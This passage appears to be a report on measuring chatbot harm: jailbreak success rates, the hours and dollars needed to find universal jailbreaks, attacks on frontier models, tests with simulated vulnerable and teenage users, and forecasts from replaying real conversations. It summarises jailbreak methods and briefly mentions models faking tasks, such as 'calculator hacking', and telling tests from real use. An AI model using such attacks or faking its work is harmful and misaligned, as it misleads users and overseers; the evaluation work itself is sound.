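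The judge's errors distort results more as safeguards improve. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge recognizes 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 5% of the failures, the measured success rate will be 5.9%, and about 85% of those counted successes will be mistakes. Repeated attempts add to the problem. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a tester who allows 100 tries will record at least one false success 99.4% of the time, even against a model that never gives harmful help. A low rate from a careful test is therefore more informative than a high rate from a careless one, because the judge's mistakes alone can produce a high rate.

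### Whether a jailbroken answer is any use

An attack can get past a refusal and still produce nothing of value. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. One kind had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, under a simple judge that only checked whether the answer avoided a list of phrases typical of refusals. The same attack had the lowest rate, 2.7%, under a stricter judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was.

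Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so they read a sample of the answers. Of 50 final answers from one of the models, 31 merely restated the request.

They also sent Llama 2 each request 100 times in its original wording. Neither judge had counted any successes when Llama 2 answered each request once, but with 100 answers per request, the simple judge counted at least one success for all 50 requests and the strict judge did for 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which helps to explain the difference. Even the strict judge's figure is worrying for a model that had no counted successes on one try. Llama 2 is old and small, and a current model with several safeguards may behave very differently.

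Jailbreaking a model can lower the quality of its answers, a loss researchers call the "jailbreak tax". When that loss is large, a partial safeguard has some value that the attack success rate doesn't measure, because the attacker gets an answer but little uplift. A novice might not notice that the instructions they get are wrong.

Developers of the most capable systems can't count on jailbreaks making a model less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute's experts were looking for attacks that preserve accuracy, whereas a simple judge can give a high score to any attack whose output doesn't sound like a refusal. The loss of accuracy is therefore probably smaller for skilled attackers, who worry developers most, than for clumsy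 ones.

### The cost in hours and dollars

The number of tries is a poor measure of effort when one try takes a second and another takes a day. The institute instead records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one for every system they have tested. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to find one for a leading system and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later. They broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the second. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

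That comparison involves only two systems, in one of the fields that developers defend most heavily. It is good evidence that a developer can make attacks much harder, but weak evidence about how quickly safeguards are improving in general. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Open-weight models were broken about as quickly as the poorly defended closed ones.

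Davies attributes the progress more to deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers, than to smarter models. The institute checked this with attacks from a public competition and found that differences in the models' general ability, as measured by a standard test, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if its separate monitor is weaker, because the attacker and the model may be able to communicate in ways the monitor can't follow. Developers therefore have to test each new model, however well the last one did.

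The institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 suggest that experts can still break even a well-funded developer's safeguards within hours, although outsiders without the institute's inside information would probably need longer.

An attacker also has to find each jailbreak only once. If an attacker spends 7 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then uses it for 1,000 requests, the search took about 25 seconds per request. If the attacker shares it, other people can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. A developer who detects and patches jailbreaks quickly can therefore increase the effort per harmful answer, even if the first search becomes no harder.

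FAR.AI measures the cost of the search in dollars, which lets it compare different companies' models. For the July 2026 tests described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that recombines the parts automatically. It then tested four leading models under identical conditions, sending them several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. For each model, it calculated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak that met FAR.AI's three-quarters standard.

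For Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, an attack that worked across every domain cost $58, and one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of one search method, not a market price or a guarantee, and FAR.AI held back some attacks. The headline figures also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert work on the attacks increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. A skilled person might therefore break either of the two strongest models for much less than $14,000, as the institute's success with GPT-5.6 suggests.

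The cost gap between the models still matters a lot for some attackers. Many teenagers could afford $58, and FAR.AI says some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. $14,000 would deter nearly all casual misusers and many lone novices, but it is a small expense for a criminal group or a state. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found has a known defense, and has proposed a minimum standard on that basis.

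The dollars, hours and tries needed to break a safeguard all depend on the tester's methods. Nguyen and colleagues note that two attacks that each produce 25 answers can need very different amounts of computing power, because some use additional models to write and score the prompts. An expert's hours depend on the expert, and a dollar figure will fall when computing gets cheaper or someone publishes a better toolkit. Testers could give a fuller picture by reporting the attack's success rate at several levels of spending. A safeguard that holds until an attacker spends $50 and then collapses has a different value from one that weakens slowly, even if both show the same success rate at $100.

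### Refusing more and resisting more

FAR.AI counts only reusable attacks, so a model can do well in these tests and still give harmful answers to many separate attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

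Two kinds of attack, adaptive and single-try, covered all the requests for all three models. Adaptive attacks revise the prompt based on the model's answers, and one attempt can include several revisions. Single-try attacks get no feedback.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both kinds together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
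| Adaptive attacks, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive attacks, attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Single-try attacks, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Single-try attacks, attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Attacks succeeded least often against Fable 5 overall, but it returned no text in 44% of attempts. When it did reply, adaptive attacks broke it almost as often as they broke Opus 4.8. An attacker fails either way, so the rate over all attempts is the better measure of protection. But if Fable 5 stops just as readily on legitimate requests, part of its protection comes from a tendency to over-refuse. Franco sent only harmful requests, so the results don't measure how often that happens.

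Refusal rates can't explain the results for single-try attacks. These attacks were more than ten times as likely to succeed against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, as against Fable 5, even when Franco counted only attempts that got a reply. In the same release, the success rate of adaptive attacks on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A developer can therefore strengthen one part of a model while another gets weaker, and a single average would hide both changes.

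Well-known disguises that do not adapt succeeded in only 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the same number on Fable 5. The safeguards therefore help against casual misusers, who are likely to copy an old trick from the internet and give up when it fails. Successful adaptive attacks usually needed only one or two revisions, so the ability to adapt helped more than persistence.

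These results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A few hundred successes, each on a different request, do not show that any single attack works on three quarters of a domain. FAR.AI also concentrated on a few extreme threats, and the attack success rate against Fable 5 in Franco's cybersecurity category was only 0.28%. A model may produce a single abusive message and still hinder someone planning a long cyberattack.

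Franco's absolute figures are less reliable than the pattern. The judges varied widely, with the strictest confirming 20% of the answers it saw and the most lenient 66.5%. Opus 4.8 would have looked slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote had been enough, but Fable 5.1 looks three times as bad when all five votes are required. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may have inflated the difference. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts against human judgments on a large scale.

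### Tests of one layer and of the whole system

Franco accessed the models through an ordinary programming interface, without reproducing the system prompts, filters and monitoring used in finished products. OpenAI also runs its main jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards. These tests probably overstate how easily someone could break the finished product, but they are still useful because a developer needs to know what would happen if an attacker got past the filters.

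OpenAI reports two kinds of jailbreak test in the GPT-6 Astra card. The first uses a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. In the second, attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns, and OpenAI scores the model by its worst-case defender success rate. Astra did better than earlier models on both. The second result is stronger evidence of protection against new attacks, because OpenAI kept those attackers out of Astra's training and they differ considerably from the attackers used in training.

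OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about that model's safeguards, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of such a gap can come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI built its fixed set by having attacker models look for ways to break its older models, and it warns that the older models score lower for that reason. Astra's developers also already know these prompts, while a real attacker would look for prompts that break Astra.

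New releases do not always resist jailbreaks better than earlier ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November 2026 system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance decline in both models. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz thinks fixed part of the problem.

Outside testers found a related weakness before the release. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested several versions of the model, some with the biological filters switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version without the filters rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, which SecureBio had not seen in earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test.

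Every version with the full production safeguards had refused those requests from the start. A tester who saw only the finished product would have concluded that nothing was wrong, although the filters provided nearly all the protection. Testing the whole system gives a better estimate of what an attacker can get today, but results for a single layer show how much depends on the others, which matters when judging several safeguards together.

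### How many people would try

Adversarial testers choose how many attacks to run, so their results don't show how many people would attack a real product. Franco warns that, at millions of interactions a day, success rates like these mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. But the rates apply only to attacks, and most of those interactions are ordinary conversations.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 2.72% of attacks succeed. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, attackers get harmful output 272 times a day. If one in a million is an attack, the same success rate gives them harmful output about once every four days.

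The figures for money and time have a similar gap. These tests don't show how many people would give up at each level, though it seems obvious that fewer will pay $14,000 than $58, or spend 7 hours instead of 10 minutes. Professional testers are paid to continue, and competitors may enjoy the challenge. A person who wants to harass a classmate might give up after the first refusal, move to another chatbot, or spend the whole weekend trying. The value of making an attack 40 times as slow depends largely on how common each of those reactions is.

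## Tests with simulated ordinary and vulnerable users

Many people who get a harmful answer from a chatbot were not attacking it. To simulate these people, testers write questions such users might ask, play an invented character, or have a second AI model play the user. A person or a model then grades the replies. These tests are more relevant to the default harm rate than adversarial tests are, but none measures it directly.

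### The same advice for different people

Whether advice is safe can depend on who receives it. A suggestion to fast may be harmless for a healthy adult but could put someone who takes insulin in the hospital. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such differences matter. The researchers used AI models to turn Reddit posts into 48 questions about health and personal finance that almost anyone could ask, then put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

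OpenAI's o3 graded each reply twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without any information about the user and then with a client's profile. Without a profile, the replies scored about 5, which counts as safe. With one, they scored 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable clients but only 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable. For moderately vulnerable clients, scores for health advice fell to about 4, while scores for financial advice hardly changed. The pattern was similar for all three chatbots.

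Real users often mention their circumstances, which might help the chatbot give safer advice. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. To choose the facts for each topic, they asked 100 regular chatbot users which ones they would be most likely to mention, and 10 professionals which ones mattered most for safe advice. The added facts raised the scores for the most vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores that o3 gave when it did not see the profile. The results were similar whichever group had ranked the facts, because the two groups mostly chose the same ones.

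The size of the gap is uncertain. Nobody compared o3's grades with experts' grades, and a grader that has just read about a poor, isolated client might mark down almost any advice. Kempermann and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in the exact figures. Each test also consisted of one question and one reply, so it could not show how much a chatbot's replies would improve if it first asked about the person's situation. Still, a developer who grades replies without knowing who is asking will probably overestimate how safe they are for the most vulnerable users.

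### OpenAI's tests of distressed and young users

A single update can greatly change default behavior. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of August 15, 2025 with a version released on October 3, which OpenAI developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. An AI grader checked both models' replies in difficult conversations against OpenAI's rules.

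| Subject of the conversation | Replies within the rules, August | Replies within the rules, October |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI also tested both versions with known jailbreaks. Depending on the subject, these succeeded 3.3% to 7.4% of the time in August and 1.9% to 4.3% in October. The update cut failures in the conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania by about 90%, and the success of known jailbreaks by a third to a half. Neither figure measures what a determined attacker with new methods could have obtained.

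Newer models have improved further on tests of this kind. OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. They use difficult examples based on real conversations, and some of the simulated teenagers push against the limits. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI ran these tests with the protections for minors switched on, so the results apply to teenagers whom the system has recognized as minors.

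Astra also improved on the conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran these with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Safety context could help with the problem Kempermann and colleagues found, since the model would no longer depend entirely on what a distressed person chooses to mention in one message.

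### Why a score on hard cases is not a harm rate

ChatGPT's 72.7% failure rate in the August 2025 mental health test came from cases OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, as it later did for Astra's main benchmark. To estimate a harm rate, an evaluator also needs to know how common each kind of conversation is. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are as hard as those in the test, and it fails in 0.01% of the others. At the August failure rate, it would fail in about 727 hard conversations and 1,000 easier ones. At the October rate of 7.4%, it would fail in 74 hard ones and the same number of easier ones. Total failures would fall by only 38%, even though the failure rate on the test fell by about 90%. If 100,000 of the conversations were hard, the total would fall by 89%. We can only learn which of these is closer to the truth by measuring real conversations.

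Choosing cases that an older model failed also makes any newer model look good. Imagine two models that each fail in 1% of conversations, but in different ones. If a tester runs the second model on the conversations the first one failed, it will handle about 99% of them well. It would look far safer than the first, although the two are equally safe. Some of the October improvement may have come from this effect, but probably not most of it. OpenAI separately says that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards.

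Hard cases are still useful for checking whether a known weakness has improved. They also let a developer study dangerous situations that might appear only a few times in a random sample of a million conversations. OpenAI tests factual errors in the same way, using conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Safeguards made of instructions

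Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that in this kind of testing, some responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic also found room for improvement in child safety. It said that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt "largely dealt with" these problems without retraining the model, and it planned to address them when training later models.

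This repair is a clear example of a safeguard that changes default behavior. Someone in distress who opens Claude.ai gets the improved behavior without doing anything, though users of other companies' apps may not. A determined person might argue the model out of following an instruction, but a person in crisis who describes how they feel has no reason to try. The repair may therefore help vulnerable users of Claude.ai a lot while doing very little to limit the worst behavior a determined person can elicit.

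Anthropic tests models on both single requests and longer conversations, and a model can do better on one than on the other. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded undesirably to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so blanket refusal does not explain its safety in those conversations.

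OpenAI tested AI models acting on a user's behalf, with and without a confirmation policy. The policy is a set of instructions that tell the model when to ask the user before acting. The models did tasks in simulated email, messaging, sales and project management software, with ambiguous requests and confusingly similar files. Nobody attacked the system, and every task had a safe solution, but the user could still lose data or money.

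| Share of tasks with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any harmful outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transaction, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The instructions more than halved the harmful outcomes for Sol but made only a small difference overall for Astra, which was already much more careful. They did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them. A developer can't assume that an instruction that worked well on one model will prevent as much harm on another.

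### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, instructions, filters and features for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts earlier that summer and repeated the tests after the launch. The nonprofit's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

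The mental health test used 390 prompts, written as if by a teenager. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account, then checked what the replies to those 201 contained.

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
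| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The product therefore got clearly worse by the hotline measure but better by the trusted-adult measure. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. The psychiatrists' judgment is a reason to take the missing referrals seriously, since a teenager may have no adult they can trust.

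The averages also combine very different results for different subjects. Replies about depression named a hotline 63% of the time before the launch and 3% afterwards, while replies about drugs and alcohol went from 4% to 58%. For replies about suicide and self-harm, the rate fell from 88% to 77%. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, where the experts thought none was needed. Common Sense Media (2025) had similarly found that four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognize other mental health conditions.

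Most of these failures are omissions. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT generally did not provide self-harm methods or extreme diet plans, and always refused sexual roleplay. Its clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound. But the replies had become less urgent and harder to read, and they asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% contained one. A test that checks only for forbidden content would miss this change, even though a question might reveal an emergency.

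The new replies were also about half as long, which may explain part of the result, since a short reply has less room for a hotline, a referral and a question. OpenAI saw a similar effect on HealthBench, a public test of health conversations. GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, and the score fell from 57.0 to 53.2 because the answers covered fewer of the details graders looked for. A shorter answer may be easier for a frightened teenager to use, but only if it keeps the most important information.

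The before-and-after comparison can't show that ChatGPT for Teens caused any of these changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods. Common Sense Media acknowledges this limitation. It also did not calculate how well its graders agreed.

### Parental alerts and other product features

The dispute between Common Sense Media and OpenAI is mainly about alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and played four teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert. Common Sense Media's longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an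 hour of the disclosure.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate". OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help pages. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its conclusions. ABC News also notes that the group receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews.

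OpenAI's objection weakens the result considerably, because the lack of an alert from an account linked an hour earlier shows only that the feature was not yet on. The accounts linked for more than three hours are better evidence of a real gap in the alerts, but Common Sense Media doesn't say how many there were. Its theory that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations, rather than on how serious one message is, rests on only four alerts. The three-hour delay, which OpenAI had not explained, is still a problem for parents, who might set up the alerts because their child is already in trouble.

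Teenagers who claim to be adults may not get the protections. Over seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts on topics like middle school and puberty, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned their age in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teen version. OpenAI's own tests for minors do not cover this failure because they start with the protections on.

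Other features steer teenagers without stopping them. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats begin in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. Common Sense Media calls Study Hours "a default, not a lock". A student can leave the tutoring mode by slightly editing a message, and in the test, ChatGPT completed every assignment after this edit. Outside Study Hours, a reminder suggesting the tutoring mode appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments.

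That description is accurate, but the feature may still be useful. The testers always carried on past the reminder, so the 100% figure applies only to students who insist. The testers did not measure how many tired 13-year-olds would accept the hint and continue with the tutor.

### Long conversations

Long conversations create two problems. First, small chances of failure add up over many replies, as they do over an attacker's many tries. If each reply has a 99.5% chance of being safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 100 replies has a 39% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. A person who talks to a chatbot for hours every night could reach 100 replies within days.

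Second, the safeguards may weaken as the conversation goes on. A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole text so far, and in a long conversation, earlier messages make up much more of that text than the developer's instructions do. If the model has already accepted a user's false belief or adopted an affectionate tone, it may keep doing so. It may also lose track of a warning sign from much earlier. Some of the lawsuits over users' deaths involve these long conversations.

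OpenAI looks for such failures by having simulated users hold long conversations with its models about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user responds to what the model says, so the conversation can develop in ways a fixed script would not allow. OpenAI grades every model reply and reports the share that follow its rules. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects, while two smaller models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as their predecessors.

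These results are good evidence that developers can improve behavior in long conversations, but the percentage of safe replies doesn't show when the unsafe ones occur. A model that fails on 1% of replies throughout a conversation would get the same score as one that gives 90 safe replies and then fails on one of the next ten. The second model would be much more dangerous for people who have the longest conversations. To measure directly whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, a tester could send the same worrying message early in some conversations and late in others, then compare the replies.

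Common Sense Media's testers saw individual failures of this kind. One tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. Late in another conversation, after a tester had described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, the app asked which of two replies the tester preferred. About an hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an app store rating. These cases show that the model or the product around it can fail to take account of a crisis the user has described, but they don't show how often this happens or that the length of the conversation was the cause.

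Product features meant for heavy users can have the same weakness. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, Common Sense Media saw only two reminders to take a break, both in chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts across several chats over three hours saw none. This suggests that the reminders depend on the length of a single chat, in which case a teenager who keeps opening new chats could use ChatGPT all evening without a reminder.

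### Training models to fail less badly

A safeguard can also reduce harm by making the remaining failures milder. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) introduced safe-completion training, which OpenAI uses as an alternative to teaching a model either to answer fully or to refuse. Under the older method, the model's response depends heavily on how suspicious a request sounds. OpenAI's earlier model o3, for example, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting firework material but refused when the same question sounded slightly more sinister.

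Safe-completion training focuses on the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practices on many requests and receives a reward for each reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the rules gets 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A flat refusal might get 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness would get a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Minor violations reduce the reward less than severe ones, so training discourages the worst details even when the model misjudges where the limit is.

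Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, and two smaller models that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them for safety. In both comparisons, an AI grader rated the unsafe replies from the model with the new training as less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies, so the total number of such harmful replies fell by an even larger proportion.

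GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, so the method probably explains only part of that result. The comparison between the two smaller models has fewer such differences and shows smaller gains. On a sample of 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior, human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's rules rated 90% of replies safe with the new training and 87% with the old. The share they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. The reviewers found the new replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old ones in 30%. On openly malicious requests for illegal help, the AI grader found slightly more unsafe replies with the new training, but these were probably less severe.

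The method lowers both the chance and the severity of harmful output in the expected-harm sum. It also reduces the harm from over-refusal, because fewer people are refused outright. It may help ordinary and vulnerable users most, since they usually accept the reply they are given. A determined attacker could ask for the missing details in another way or piece them together from several harmless-looking answers. A test that grades each reply separately would not detect this.

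## Harm rates measured in real conversations

A developer can measure the default harm rate by grading the replies in a random sample of real conversations. Hard cases appear in such a sample only as often as they do in real use. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has no real conversations with it yet.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI gets around this problem by replaying old conversations with the new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

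1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have an AI grader check each reply for every kind of misbehavior on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

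If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 sampled replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the model.

Because the messages come from real users, the new model has few clues that it is in a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

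The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. A more flattering new model might have encouraged a confused user from the start, which the simulation would miss. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so this limitation may matter little for average rates, but it could still matter for people who have very long conversations.

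### Forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviors, of which eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. They finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

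*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated ChatGPT and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce.

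Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard-case tests, which reuse real prompts that earlier models handled badly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard-case tests in 7 (54%). When they included behaviors that have no hard-case test, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The table shows some of the results.

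| Models and type of content | Failures on hard cases | Simulated rate per 100,000 turns | Real rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to 5.1, help with violent crime | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
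| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, help with non-violent crime | 7.7% → 0.0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the hard cases about violent crime, but it helped with violent crime much less often in real use. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts about non-violent crime, yet it still broke the rules on non-violent crime about 11 times per 100,000 real turns, so even a perfect score on hard cases can be misleading. The extremism figures are less reliable than the others, because GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 represents only about two replies in its sample.

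The 92% figure overstates how useful the method would be before a release, when nobody knows which rates will change a lot. For the 14 smaller changes in the same kinds of content, the simulation got the direction right 8 times and the hard-case tests 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

Assuming that the new model would behave like the old one also worked well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviors but was no more accurate overall. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. The simulation is therefore useful for warning of large changes, but a developer shouldn't rely much on the exact rates it predicts.

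A model's harm rate can also change during its deployment. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A single published rate therefore describes a model only for the period when it was measured.

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset of anonymized conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in it got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could probably use WildChat to notice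 that a problem had become ten times as common, but not to check a company's claim that it had cut failures by a third.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment rules. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, and disallowed mental health replies to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It found no other significant changes and expected about the same amount of disallowed content overall.

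Either of the two changes could be due to chance. OpenAI used a statistical test that gives a false alarm for up to one in ten unchanged categories, and it did not correct for testing several categories. Sexual content is also expected to rise by a factor of only about 1.4, and the method has a poor record of predicting the direction of changes that small. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

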